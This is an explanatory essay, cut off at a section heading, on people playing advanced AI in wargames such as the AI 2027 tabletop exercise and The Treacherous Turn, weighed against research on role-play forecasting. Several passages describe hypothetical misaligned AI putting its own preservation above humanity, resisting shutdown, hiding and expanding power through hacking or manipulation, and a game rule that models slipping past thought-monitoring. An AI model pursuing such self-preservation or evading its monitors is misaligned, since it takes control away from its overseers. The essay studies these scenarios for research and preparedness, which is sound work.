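# Humans playing advanced AI in wargames and role-play exercises

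## What are these exercises, and how does one run?

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions for opposing sides and see consequences that depend on one another's choices. Wargames date back to late 18th-century Prussia, and in the early games two teams competed on a board that represented territory. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) trace their later use in diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations, and their spread beyond the military to business, medicine and education.

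Since the late 2010s, researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence have run wargames about it. Players take the roles of governments, AI companies and other bodies that influence how the technology develops, and they play through months or years of imagined events in an afternoon. In some of these games, another person, called the AI player, makes decisions for an AI system that is far more capable in the scenario than anyone in the room.

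Most of these games are tabletop exercises, in which the players sit around a table and talk, usually for a few timed rounds. According to the EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* entry, emergency planners use the same term for an informal meeting in which a team discusses its roles and responses, usually with a facilitator's help. The facilitator runs the game, describes the world and announces what happened. Each round stands for a longer period in the imagined world, so half an hour of talk may cover a whole season.

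Somebody also has to decide whether an attempted move succeeds. This is called adjudication, and it can be based on judgement, fixed rules, dice or a mixture. In *Shall We Play a Game*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues count both chess and Dungeons & Dragons as wargames in a broad sense. On the open-ended side of their spectrum, players describe their moves in ordinary language and adjudicators propose outcomes. AI exercises are far toward that side. If the player for a company tries to win over a senator, no rule is likely to cover it, so the facilitator has to invent the senator and decide how they respond.

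A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended. Mirror-imaging, a term from intelligence work, is an analyst's error of assuming that an opponent thinks as the analyst does. Analysts worried about making this error with foreign governments, which unlike AI systems are made up of people, long before anyone worried about AI.

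### What the organisers want from a game

Some organisers run these exercises to train people. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had senior officials act as cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis so that they could engage with the risks in a practical way. An exercise like this succeeds if the officials come out better prepared, even if a real crisis would unfold differently.

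Others want to explore what could happen. Sentient Futures, an organisation that works on the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, brought 19 leaders of the animal movement to a game in Warsaw in September 2025 to see how their campaign strategies held up under fast AI progress. *AGI animals wargame* presents the results as a starting point rather than a prediction, and notes that the game's quality depended on how well participants could model their characters. To encourage variety, Avin and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that one action in ten should be one the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening in reality. Over several rounds with several players, a game run this way will contain a handful of unlikely moves, which helps to uncover surprises but means that no single playthrough is anybody's best guess about the future.

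Forecasting is the most demanding use of these exercises. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they surpass people at everything. The team writes in *About Us* that more than a dozen tabletop exercises, with hundreds of different people, informed the scenario. The summary that Manuel copied into his Effective Altruism Forum repost of *AI 2027* lists wargames as an input alongside trend extrapolation, expert feedback and the team's record of earlier forecasts.

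How much a bias matters depends on what the exercise is used for. Suppose that people who play the AI tend to wait longer before making a hostile move than a real system would. An official who is learning whom to call in a crisis loses little, because the game still gives them a crisis to practice on. Someone exploring what could happen sees too few early attacks, but each game still shows something that might happen. Someone who forecasts an AI's behavior by counting the games in which it waited will be badly misled, because the count reflects the players' patience rather than a real system's.

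Playing more games does not remove the bias introduced by AI players. If an event has real probability *p*, and the AI players' habits shift its frequency in the game by *b*, then over many games the observed share settles at *p* + *b*. The forecaster cannot work out *b* from the games alone.

A single exercise often has to serve several purposes. The hosts of the podcast episode *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project, and presented his wargames both as preparation for superintelligence and as a way to help forecast how AI will develop. Both claims may be true, but each needs its own evidence, and a participant's report that the game was useful is mostly evidence about preparation.

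### Three ways to put an AI in a game

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a human plays the AI. Most of what follows is about this arrangement, but designers can also choose from two others.

One way to include AI in an exercise is to treat it as a set of technologies that the players develop. In the more structured of the two games that Avin and colleagues describe, eight players run the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, Alphabet and Tencent. Each organisation has a limited stock of AI "talent" to assign to projects every turn. The projects lie on a technology tree, a chart on which earlier inventions unlock later ones, and players roll one die for each unit of talent assigned to a project. A success gives the organisation a new technology, or a product with a listed effect on the world. Players don't consider whether the AI has goals of its own, because in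 this design it is something that a government or company owns. The work grew into the game Intelligence Rising, and the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists five versions for different audiences.

The remaining option is a scripted AI, whose actions the designers write into the scenario beforehand. In one RAND exercise, the scenario has an AI take control of robots, drones and the control systems of critical infrastructure, and the participants have to respond. The designers can spend weeks planning clever moves for a scripted AI, but it cannot react when the players do something the designers did not foresee.

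Designers can also switch between these options when they adapt a game. Sentient Futures first ran the AI Futures exercise unchanged, to learn the mechanics, and then rewrote it around farm animals. The roles listed for the Warsaw version included governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, advocates, funders and the media, but not an AI. After the second of four rounds, the organisers announced that American laboratories had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

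Only a human player gives the game an AI that has purposes and can also respond to what the others do. This makes human players appealing for the role, but it also allows mirror-imaging, in which players assume the AI thinks as they do. The role can also fail if nobody defines it clearly. When D. Scott Phoenix tested a game called *The Endgame* in Berkeley with about 40 players, three of them formed a team called "The AI". In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer who took part recalls that some playtesters could not tell whether this team was a superintelligence or a group of human criminals with hijacked AI models. The designer proposes that the AI players begin as near-spectators and gain powers as the companies in the game release better models, with their current abilities kept secret from everyone else.

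### One exercise from the AI's chair

The AI Futures Project says its exercise has been run more than 30 times, and that it takes four hours and involves 8 to 14 people. Past participants include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists.

Play starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that writes software better than any person. China has stolen a copy and is running it too, and research is accelerating on both sides. The AI Futures Project chose this moment because it is the last point in the scenario that feels to the team "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The team thinks major government intervention is unlikely before then, but that governments will consider extreme moves afterwards. Because the game begins roughly where the team's confidence in its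 forecast ends, it is better suited to exploring what might happen next than to checking the forecast.

Steven Adler, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, played the AI in one of these sessions. He published his account, subtitled "My afternoon as a rogue artificial intelligence", in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* on 24 June 2025.

About a dozen people sat around a conference table. The players acting as the US President and the White House chief of staff sat across from Adler, and one participant on his left represented the entire AI safety community. A member of the AI 2027 team facilitated. Each player had a character with some influence over AI and tried to achieve that character's goals, drawing on experience in fields such as AI and national security.

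Adler's first job was to roll dice to determine his AI's starting values. The result was bad for the humans, but it could have been worse. His AI was not evil, but it would put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity if the two ever conflicted.

The game then ran in 30-minute rounds, each representing a few months. Adler's character grew more capable each round, including at training still more powerful AI systems. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes some of the mechanics of a later version of the game. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, using dice when the outcome is uncertain. The roles are the US government, the leadership and the safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs. A turn takes about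 half an hour and covers one to three months.

A four-hour game has time for at most eight such turns, so it can cover between eight months and two years of imagined time, or less after allowing time to explain the rules and take a break. One person who had also played *The Endgame* remembered an AI Futures game that lasted more than six hours.

The Montréal version opens in January 2028, nine months later than the original. Its opening AI is also different. It works like a remote employee, codes as well as the company's best engineers and matches human experts on a widening range of other tasks. The organisers evidently keep revising the starting position, so results from different years do not all come from the same game.

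The scenario mostly determines how fast the AI improves. *AI 2027* measures the speed-up with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. In the text that Manuel reposted, the leading company has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and triples its pace with the next model in January 2027. Over the rest of that year, its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. *AI 2027* describes this as roughly a median guess and says the real process could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster.

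A game cannot represent that much uncertainty, so it uses the central guess. Governments and companies in the game can try to interfere with the schedule, for instance by negotiating a pause, but the organisers set the default pace. If the AI has become superhuman by the fifth round, the players have learned nothing about how quickly AI improves. Early exercises also informed the scenario that now sets the pace of the exercises, and a member of the team that wrote it serves as facilitator. This circularity is only partial, because the scenario's path through 2026 relies heavily on trends in computing power and benchmark scores, but it is still a good reason not to treat agreement between the games and the scenario as independent confirmation of either.

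According to the AI Futures Project, most runs end with the development of superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. Dice decide whether the AI follows human intentions or is misaligned, so both outcomes occur.

The detailed rules are harder to find. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* advertised for a developer to build an internet version, in which language models could play the other characters and millions of people might eventually take part. A would-be developer replied that they had found "precious little mechanical information" and asked whether anyone had written up what the exercise involved. This hardly matters for a workshop, since the facilitator knows what to do, but it makes the results harder to use as evidence, because an outsider cannot easily tell how differently two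 facilitators would rule on the same move. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, the player who had tried both games wished for accurate responses to people's creative strategies and felt that both formats depended too much on a game master's hurried rulings.

### Goals by lot, and many AIs in one chair

Later games use a more elaborate version of Adler's dice, in which the AI player draws the AI's goals from a distribution of aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two. The combinations are probably the most interesting, because the player has to work out what an AI with mixed motives would do.

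In one later game, the AI wanted power, but within some ethical limits. It also wanted to follow its specification, the document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. The players used OpenAI's current specification as a reference. In their reading, the AI's first priority was principles such as human rights, and its second was obeying the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before anyone starts to use it. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it suddenly mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the system prompt.

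Drawing the AI's goals by lot prevents the AI player from making it friendly or villainous simply because they expect real AI to be that way. The player still decides what an AI with those goals would do in each situation, which requires most of the judgement. The designers set the odds, so if the AI turns out to be misaligned in half of a series of games, this mostly reflects how they weighted the draw.

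A company can run a very large number of copies of one model, and several companies have their own models, so the AI player controls a population of AIs, grouped into a few factions. In the game with the power struggle, AIs with different system prompts had different goals and often came into conflict, though the same player controlled them all. The copies running in OpenAI's data centres counted as one army because they had nearly the same instructions. They made up about 20% of all AIs at the start and somewhat more than half at one point. The five largest factions together held around 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people.

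A reader of one player's account objected that this was far too few. The reader argued that a model gets many of its goals from its prompt, so the world should contain thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with different goals. A participant replied that the game did allow for many minor AIs, which could make trouble or give warnings, but that computing power was so unevenly distributed that only one to four factions mattered strategically.

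This seems a reasonable model of who holds power, but it assumes that copies with the same instructions cooperate smoothly, which the game cannot test. It also leaves one person to play both sides of a conflict between two AIs. That person will struggle to forget one side's plans while playing the other, as people do when they play chess against themselves.

### Kokotajlo's first idea

Before the AI Futures Project existed, Kokotajlo proposed a different kind of game, a role-playing game like Dungeons & Dragons. All the players together would play the AI, or a society of AIs on one server. The AI would be secretly misaligned and want to take over the world. The game master, who acts as facilitator, would play everyone else, from the scientists who built the AI to the politicians in Washington.

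Kokotajlo's proposal tried to build two kinds of superhuman ability into the rules. An AI may think faster than people, so the players could stop the game clock at any time, discuss the situation at length and question the game master about the background. With a high enough speed score, they could do a year's research in an instant of game time. An AI may also think better than people, so the players would get tokens that let them undo what they had just done. Each time the AI improved itself, it would earn another token, and the players could spend several at once to go back further. An undone move represented a plan whose flaws a wiser agent would have seen before trying it.

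The undo token lets players take back moves that turn out badly. After enough attempts, they will do as well as the best plan they can think of that the game master will accept. But they can't use a plan that none of them thinks of, however many tokens they have.

Other rules reflected further ways in which an AI differs from a person. If copies of the AI could not communicate, the game master would take some players into another room and have each group act as one copy. If the developers could read the AI's thoughts, certain words would raise the alarm when any player said them aloud, and the list of forbidden words would grow. The AI would have scores for hacking and modelling humans instead of strength and toughness. Some upgrades might create a new AI that did not share the old one's goals, so the players would face an alignment problem themselves.

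The same proposal contained a second game, a variant of the strategy computer game StarCraft. A player could build a supercomputer that would summon another human from a higher skill level. The newcomer would start with nothing except the supercomputer. With some probability they would be aligned and win only if their summoner won. Otherwise they would win only if everyone else lost. Alignment research centres, another type of building, would improve the odds of alignment, but only the newcomer would know whether they were aligned. The summoner could give the newcomer troops and keep tanks around the supercomputer as a safeguard. Nobody has to pretend to be a superior mind in this game, because the summoned player really is more skilled than the summoner. But that advantage is limited to one computer game, and no human player can be summoned who surpasses all humans in politics and science.

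Kokotajlo hoped early on that such games would spread awareness of AI risk and reveal dangers that nobody had thought of. He also hoped that watching machine-learning researchers and policy specialists play would let him forecast how the real scientists, executives and politicians would behave.

In *The Treacherous Turn is finished*, Kokotajlo announced that the role-playing game was complete. It had begun as a project he mentored at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field. The players jointly act as a misaligned AI in the modern world, while the game master plays the humans who oppose them. In the introductory scenario, they are a game-playing AI that finds itself in an unfamiliar game where expressions of human happiness are the score. An accompanying web tool tracks the AI's upgrades, its long computations and the passage of time. Kokotajlo recommended the game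 as a way to practise thinking like a hypothetical misaligned AI, but also wrote that the team had optimised it almost entirely to be fun. Fun is a reasonable aim, but it conflicts with realism when the realistic outcome would be dull to play.

In the AI Futures exercise, the AI is again an ordinary role, one of about a dozen. Adler mentions no undo tokens or power to stop the clock, and in his account the AI gets the same half hour as the President.

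### The difficulty of the part

Players in an AI Futures game are instructed to act as their character realistically would, given its knowledge and incentives. This is reasonable to ask of most players. Someone who plays the President, for example, can draw on what past presidents did, and the other players can object when a move looks wrong. Nobody has seen a superintelligence act, so the AI player has no record to draw on and the other players have none to judge the performance by.

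Adler admitted that his plans were "probably all worse than what an actual superintelligence could dream up." He expected the AI to become smarter than he was fairly early in the game, with rounds still left to play. One discussant in *AI 92 behind the curve* thought the AIs were the most challenging role in a tabletop game of this kind. An early reader of Kokotajlo's proposal doubted that such a game could work at all, because it is hard to simulate an adversary smarter than the players, and if the simulation succeeded, the players would lose and have no fun.

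A person playing a superintelligent AI can't think of every plan the AI could, so other people in the room have to assume that better plans exist. Often the facilitator does this, letting a mediocre plan succeed on the grounds that a superintelligence would have found a better one. Sometimes everyone at the table does it. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant in an exercise based on *AI 2027* recalls how the players judged the prospects of an AI that was hiding on a few computers at the end of the game. They largely agreed that it would find a way to expand its power, perhaps by manipulating people, hacking, or "something we'd never even think of". They may well be right, but no one had made the decisive move or could say what it was, so their verdict came from what they already believed about superintelligence.

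## How well does role-play predict what people decide?

The best evidence that role-play can predict decisions comes from disputes between people, such as strikes, takeovers and conflicts over water. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong collected most of it. They gave different groups of forecasters descriptions of real conflicts and counted how often each group picked the decision the parties had made.

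*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) opens with the story of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. In 1999 the government split the rest of the state monopoly into three competitors, and Contact wanted to know how they would behave. Its executives role-played the managers of the generating companies, but they ignored the result because their actions in the game were so far from what they believed about the market. One of Contact's managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future". One company's hindsight is weak evidence, so Green set up a proper comparison.

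### Real conflicts in disguise

Green used six conflicts, each between a few decision-makers with a lot at stake. A Dutch artists' union wanted financial support from the government. An appliance maker proposed to sell through supermarkets. American football players and team owners fought over revenue, nurses and hospital managers fought over pay, and the managers of a steel company fought over an expensive investment. The board of a drug company had to decide what to do about a drug called Panalba, and the company's interests conflicted with those of the people who took it.

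Green wanted cases that participants were unlikely to recognise, and most of the descriptions used different names. Each description came with three to six possible decisions, and a forecast was correct if it matched the decision actually made. Someone choosing at random would have been right 27% of the time on average.

In the simplest method, called unaided judgement, 290 people with no special knowledge read a description of a conflict and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green also wrote to 558 specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Twenty-one of them sent predictions. For the role-play method, 933 people, most of them university students, acted out the conflicts in groups.

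In the nurses' dispute, two players took the management side, two took the union side and one was the mediator. Each player read their own role before the description of the conflict. They put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and arranged their own meetings. They could improvise and talk privately, but if the two sides had not agreed within half an hour, they had to accept the mediator. Each player then marked the option that matched what the group had decided. If a group ran out of time, its players marked what they thought would have happened next.

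Averaged over the six conflicts, unaided judgement was right 28% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the role-players 64%. The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement came mostly from Panalba, where 84% of their predictions were correct, compared with 76% for role-play. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, recalculated the averages without this case because nobody played the drug's consumers, so the board had no opponent. Over the remaining five conflicts, the game theorists' average fell to 28%, about the same as guessing, and the role-players' fell to 61%.

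Other forecasting researchers suggested that Green had picked the wrong kinds of conflict for game theory. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three cases of types that game theorists had chosen for their own published predictions: a 1975 dispute in which Iraq and Syria nearly went to war over the Euphrates, a telephone company's takeover bid, and an employee's complaint about her pay grade. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision in the combined results, excluding Panalba.

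| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players and owners | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
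| Nurses and management | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by luck once in 256 tries. Before talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate each method would be. The respondents expected game theorists to do better, with a median guess of 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

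A single role-play was still wrong more than a third of the time. The most common answer across all the groups that played a conflict was more accurate, matching the real decision in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the artists' dispute, where the government gave in to the artists' demands and the most common answer was close but wrong. More groups would not have fixed this, because they tended to err in the same direction.

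People who can't organise a role-play are often advised to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Green and Armstrong tested this advice on nine conflicts in *Role Thinking* (2011). They asked 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 novices, who were second-year university students, to think through how each party would see the situation. The experts' predictions were right 31% of the time and the novices' 33%, compared with 28% for chance. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

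One other method, structured analogies, had an accuracy in between. Forecasters looked systematically for similar past conflicts and predicted from how those had ended. They were right 45% of the time, according to Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*. The method is not much use for superintelligence, which has no past cases.

### How far to trust these results

Some reviewers of the 2002 paper thought 21 game theorists were too few. Armstrong replied that an expert who predicts other people's behaviour draws on knowledge of many people, so five to 20 experts are usually enough. That is a fair answer, but the small number of conflicts is the bigger weakness. Role-plays with hundreds of students can reliably show what the method predicts for a nurses' strike, but they give little evidence about disputes in general. Green conceded that eight conflicts are a small sample for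 such a surprising result.

The choice of cases could also have favoured role-play if researchers like to write about conflicts that ended unexpectedly. Armstrong checked this by splitting the six original cases into those that unaided judges found easy and those they found hard. Role-play cut errors by about half in both groups, which is reassuring, though each group had only three cases.

A harder objection is that the people who ran the sessions expected role-play to predict better than the other methods, and participants may have picked up on this. Armstrong cited earlier research which found that participants care more about looking good than about pleasing the experimenter. The game theorists had the most reason to want to look good, because Green published their names. But a session leader who knows the right answer could still steer the players without meaning to. Only a replication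 by sceptics would settle this, and Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, invited advocates of game theory to run one. Three years later he could still find no comparison of this sort except his own and Armstrong's.

Green and Armstrong were also close. Armstrong had supplied the earlier data for four of the six conflicts. He also disclosed that, with the journal editor's permission, he had promised to accept Green's paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. He expected reviewers to reject a paper with such unwelcome findings. These ties are a reason to want other researchers to replicate the results, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

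The studies are also a poor test of game theory, because the game theorists spent less than 40 minutes per conflict on average and Green saw no sign that any of them had built a formal model. This hardly matters for judging AI wargames, since the relevant comparison is between acting out a conflict and only thinking about it.

The answer lists matter more. Green or Armstrong drew up most of them after the conflicts were over, so the right answer was always on the list. The players could also see the list while they negotiated, whereas someone playing the AI in a tabletop exercise has no such list.

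Green's players also had to get only one decision right. A four-hour AI exercise has several rounds, each starting from the results of the last. Suppose each round depends on one decision, and players get it right 62% of the time, as in the eight conflicts. They would get every decision right about 15% of the time over four rounds and about 2% over eight. This is only a rough guide, because real errors may partly cancel out, but it suggests that even excellent players would seldom predict a whole sequence of events.

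### Why acting it out might help

Armstrong's explanation is that forecasts improve as the method gets closer to the real situation. A role-play contains offers, refusals and hurt feelings, and each reply depends on the one before. Someone thinking alone about a strike has to imagine all of this and usually stops after a step or two. In a role-play, the union's players actually turn down the offer, and management's players have to decide what to do next.

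The role also changes how a person reads the facts. Green describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which people read identical material about a legal dispute. Half had learned beforehand that they would represent the complainant, and half that they would represent the defendant. Each group's view of a fair judgment favoured its own side. This bias would be a fault in a forecaster, but it is useful in a role-player because the real lawyers have it too.

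Role-play predicts decisions well only if players respond to pressure in much the same way as the people they play. In the nurses' dispute, management had already given intensive-care nurses and junior doctors a much larger raise, and the remaining nurses were angry. A student who plays a nurse has never worked on a ward, but knows what it is like to get less than someone else for similar work. The student learns the facts from the brief and reacts with real resentment, so nobody needs a theory of how resentment affects bargaining.

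Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, made it a condition of the method that players be "somewhat similar" to the people they represent. The similarity evidently does not have to be close. In some sessions Green cast people to suit their parts, giving the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the financial roles to people who were good with numbers. Five of these eight groups predicted the steel company's decision, compared with five of the nine groups he cast at random. The samples are tiny, but students did well enough in most of the conflicts that professional experience can't have been essential.

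So ordinary people can stand in for executives, union leaders and military rulers, despite differences in age, job and nationality. But every character in these studies was human, so they didn't test how accuracy changes when the character isn't a person.

### When the character is an AI

Avin and colleagues cite the work on standing in other people's shoes as evidence that role-play suits the study of AI futures. Applying that evidence to their own structured game, in which nobody plays the AI, is a modest step. Even in that game, they noticed that players had some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but knew much less about the head of a technology company or an AI laboratory.

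In a game where someone plays an AI, the evidence supports the moves made by human characters much better than those made by the AI. A frightened human player may predict well whether the President would shut down a data centre after a cyberattack, because the President would also be a frightened human, with advisers and voters. Role-play is less suited to predicting whether the AI would have launched the attack, because an AI may not get tired, feel insulted or worry about what the person across the table thinks of it. A human player can't switch off these reactions by reading a character sheet, or take on motives that no human has.

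The person playing the AI can still reason from the AI's goals to its actions. An AI that wants to keep running has a motive to resist being turned off, whatever its inner life is like. This reasoning is sound, but it is closer to what the naval students and game theorists did than to what the role-players did, and the students and theorists were right about as often as chance. Role-play's advantage seems to come from reacting as a character, but the person playing the AI has to reason about the character instead.

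Panalba is an exception, because the experts who reasoned about incentives did slightly better than the role-players. The economist Herbert Gintis, whose work Green discusses, holds that people behave like self-interested calculators in anonymous markets but quite differently when they deal with each other face to face. The drug company's board was in a situation somewhat like an anonymous market. If advanced AI systems pursue their goals in a similarly calculating way, analysis might predict their behavior better than role-play would. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from a single case and the role-players in it had no opponent.

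Human players' instincts about an advanced AI may be partly right. Present-day language models learn from human writing, and an AI built on them may keep some human habits, including a human way of bargaining. But nobody knows which habits would survive in a system far more capable than people, so players cannot tell which instincts to trust.

Mistakes in playing the AI can also make the human roles' decisions less useful as predictions. If the AI player attacks later or more openly than a real AI would, the President's player may react realistically to an event that would never have happened.

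### Playing the other party's president

People have trouble playing unfamiliar minds even when the character is human. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three senior facilitators learned from 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. An election in the game can bring a new party to the White House, and the same player then has to play a different president. The facilitators found that even American citizens were not good at switching quickly between a Democratic and a Republican president.

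These players share a language, a country and a constitution with the character, and they have watched both parties govern for years. They know far more about their character than someone who plays a superintelligence does. Part of the difficulty may come from the speed of the change, since a player who has defended one set of policies for an hour has to drop them at once. Someone playing an AI faces the same problem when the AI retrains itself or when two of its factions begin to disagree.

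The finding is an impression that three facilitators formed over almost 200 hours of play. They did not score the portrayals and had no real president to compare them with, so the finding does not support a percentage estimate. It is consistent with role-play getting worse as the character's outlook moves away from the player's own. The facilitators also saw players become more confident in portraying different actors over the four years, so practice may help, but players could have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

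### Counting games

Role-play can also be useful without predicting the future directly. The political scientists Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider have argued for using wargames to study decisions that are rare or hard to observe. In an experimental wargame, researchers recruit many teams and randomly assign each to one of two versions of a scenario that differ in only one factor, such as whether a weapon acts without human approval. If teams in one version escalate more often, that factor is the likely cause, because chance alone decided which teams played it. A crisis game played by 214 national-security experts, and also by language models, used this kind of design.

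Random assignment can remove some of the bias that makes simple counts of AI games unreliable. Let the real probability of an event be *p*₁ in one version and *p*₂ in the other, and suppose that the players' habits add the same amount *b* to both. The observed difference is then

(*p*₁ + *b*) − (*p*₂ + *b*) = *p*₁ − *p*₂

and the bias has vanished, even though neither rate is correct on its own.

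Comparing two versions of an exercise fails if the players' habits affect one version more than the other. Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI is more dangerous when it can run a million copies of itself. A human player may have no idea what to do with them and play both versions almost alike. The experiment would then show little effect because of the player's limitations.

Experiments of this kind need many games. If an event happens in 30% of games in one version and 50% in the other, researchers need roughly 90 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Each game counts as one observation no matter how many people play, so Green's 933 role-players produced only 158 forecasts.

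No series of AI tabletop exercises described so far comes close to this. If the "few" AI Futures games that ended in a third world war were three out of 30, the usual margin of error would put the long-run share of such games anywhere from about 3% to 26%. That range assumes the same game was repeated each time, but the organisers kept revising theirs. Outsiders can't correct for those changes because the project has not published a record of each game.

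Intelligence Rising did better on consistency, because its rules stayed largely the same over the 43 games. But the paper draws its findings from a structured interview with the facilitators, and reports them with words like "often" and "generally" instead of counts. Free-form games are even harder to compare. Avin and colleagues found it difficult to identify patterns in their early unstructured games, where players chose their own roles and the outcome of an action depended heavily on how the facilitator thought the world works. If the same facilitator runs ten such games, all ten results partly reflect that one person's views.

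## What does a game's clock do to an AI's speed and numbers?

A person playing an AI has to play at human speed, even if they understand its motives perfectly. When Adler played the AI, he had 30 minutes to plan a few months of its activity, and the player planning for the President had the same. Equal turns are easy to run and seem fair, but they remove advantages a real AI could have. It could think faster than a person, work through the night and run as many copies as its computers allow.

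### Half an hour for three months

A worked example gives a sense of the scale. Its inputs are assumptions, chosen to be easy to follow:

- A 30-minute round stands for three months, or 91 days, which is 2,184 hours.
- A human official works 40 hours a week for 13 weeks, or 520 hours.
- The AI runs as 1,000 copies that never stop working.
- Each copy thinks ten times as fast as a person.

To get the total thinking time, multiply the number of copies by their speed and by the hours each one works.

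| | Copies | Speed | Hours worked per round | Total hours of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official in the imagined world | 1 | 1 | 520 | 520 |
| AI in the imagined world | 1,000 | 10 | 2,184 | 21,840,000 |
| Official's player | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI player | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the game's scenario, the AI does 42,000 hours of thinking for every hour the official does, but at the table the ratio is 1 to 1. The scenario's figure assumes 1,000 copies of the AI, each thinking 10 times as fast as the official and running around the clock, which gives it 4.2 times the official's working hours.

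The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human side, because a president does not work alone. If the President's player represents 1,000 officials, the ratio in the world falls to 42 to 1, and a government with 42,000 people working on the problem would match the AI's total. Large governments employ far more people than that, though few of them work on AI. But hiring more people does not give any of them more time. In three months, each copy of the AI has 21,840 hours of consecutive thought, more than ten years of full-time work for a person. It can try an idea, find that it fails and start again many times before the official's next quarterly review.

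Adding AI players does not help represent an AI's speed or numbers if every other team is just as large. In *The Endgame*, three people played the AI, three played the US government, and three played "Capital", which stood for investors. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, the designer objects that these very different bodies all took the same types of action in the same amount of time.

Longer rounds make the problem worse. *AGI development role-playing game*, a set of rules posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, has five rounds that each stand for three years. A group may take at most one private action and two public ones per round, for a maximum of 15 actions in 15 years. That would be slow for a ministry, let alone for an AI that could run a thousand projects at once.

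### How much is the extra thinking worth?

The first hour spent on a plan usually improves it more than the hundredth, so an AI with 42,000 times an official's thinking time will not make plans that are 42,000 times better. If every doubling of thinking time improved a plan by the same amount, the AI would be about 15 improvements ahead of the official, because 42,000 is a little more than 15 doublings. That is still a large lead, but a game could plausibly represent it.

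Most projects also include work that thinking cannot speed up. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times faster. Take *k* = 1,000. A project that is half thinking and half waiting for concrete to set will finish only about twice as fast. A project that is 99% thinking will finish about 91 times as fast.

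People who study AI progress disagree about which kind of project matters most. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay by one of the people who worked on the scenario, describes two bottlenecks that sceptics expect. The first is that AI research needs experiments, which use scarce computing power however clever the researchers are. The second is that automating the economy takes further time, because people must build factories and satisfy regulators. These sceptics therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

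The scenario's authors accept part of this. They asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go if they had many AI helpers but no additional computing power, and most answered only "somewhat faster". The researchers answered in or before 2025 and were guessing about helpers they did not yet have. The authors reply that small gains compound, because each improved AI helps to build the next one. They also argue that an AI can become superintelligent inside a data centre, in about a year, before it needs any factories, so physical bottlenecks would matter only after that.

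However this dispute is resolved, equal turns matter most for moves that mostly require thinking, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software or working out what to write to a nervous senator. With only half an hour, a person playing the AI is at a severe disadvantage compared with a real AI. The lost thinking time matters much less when the move is to build a robot factory, and a game can easily let the AI finish it too quickly.

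The essay's example is Willow Run, the bomber factory that the US government asked Ford to build during the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber every hour. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligences could manage a similar industrial conversion in one year, although the essay's author is sceptical of this. If each round covers three months, the conversion would take four rounds at the scenario's pace and 12 at Ford's, which is more than a four-hour game has time for.

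### One voice for many copies

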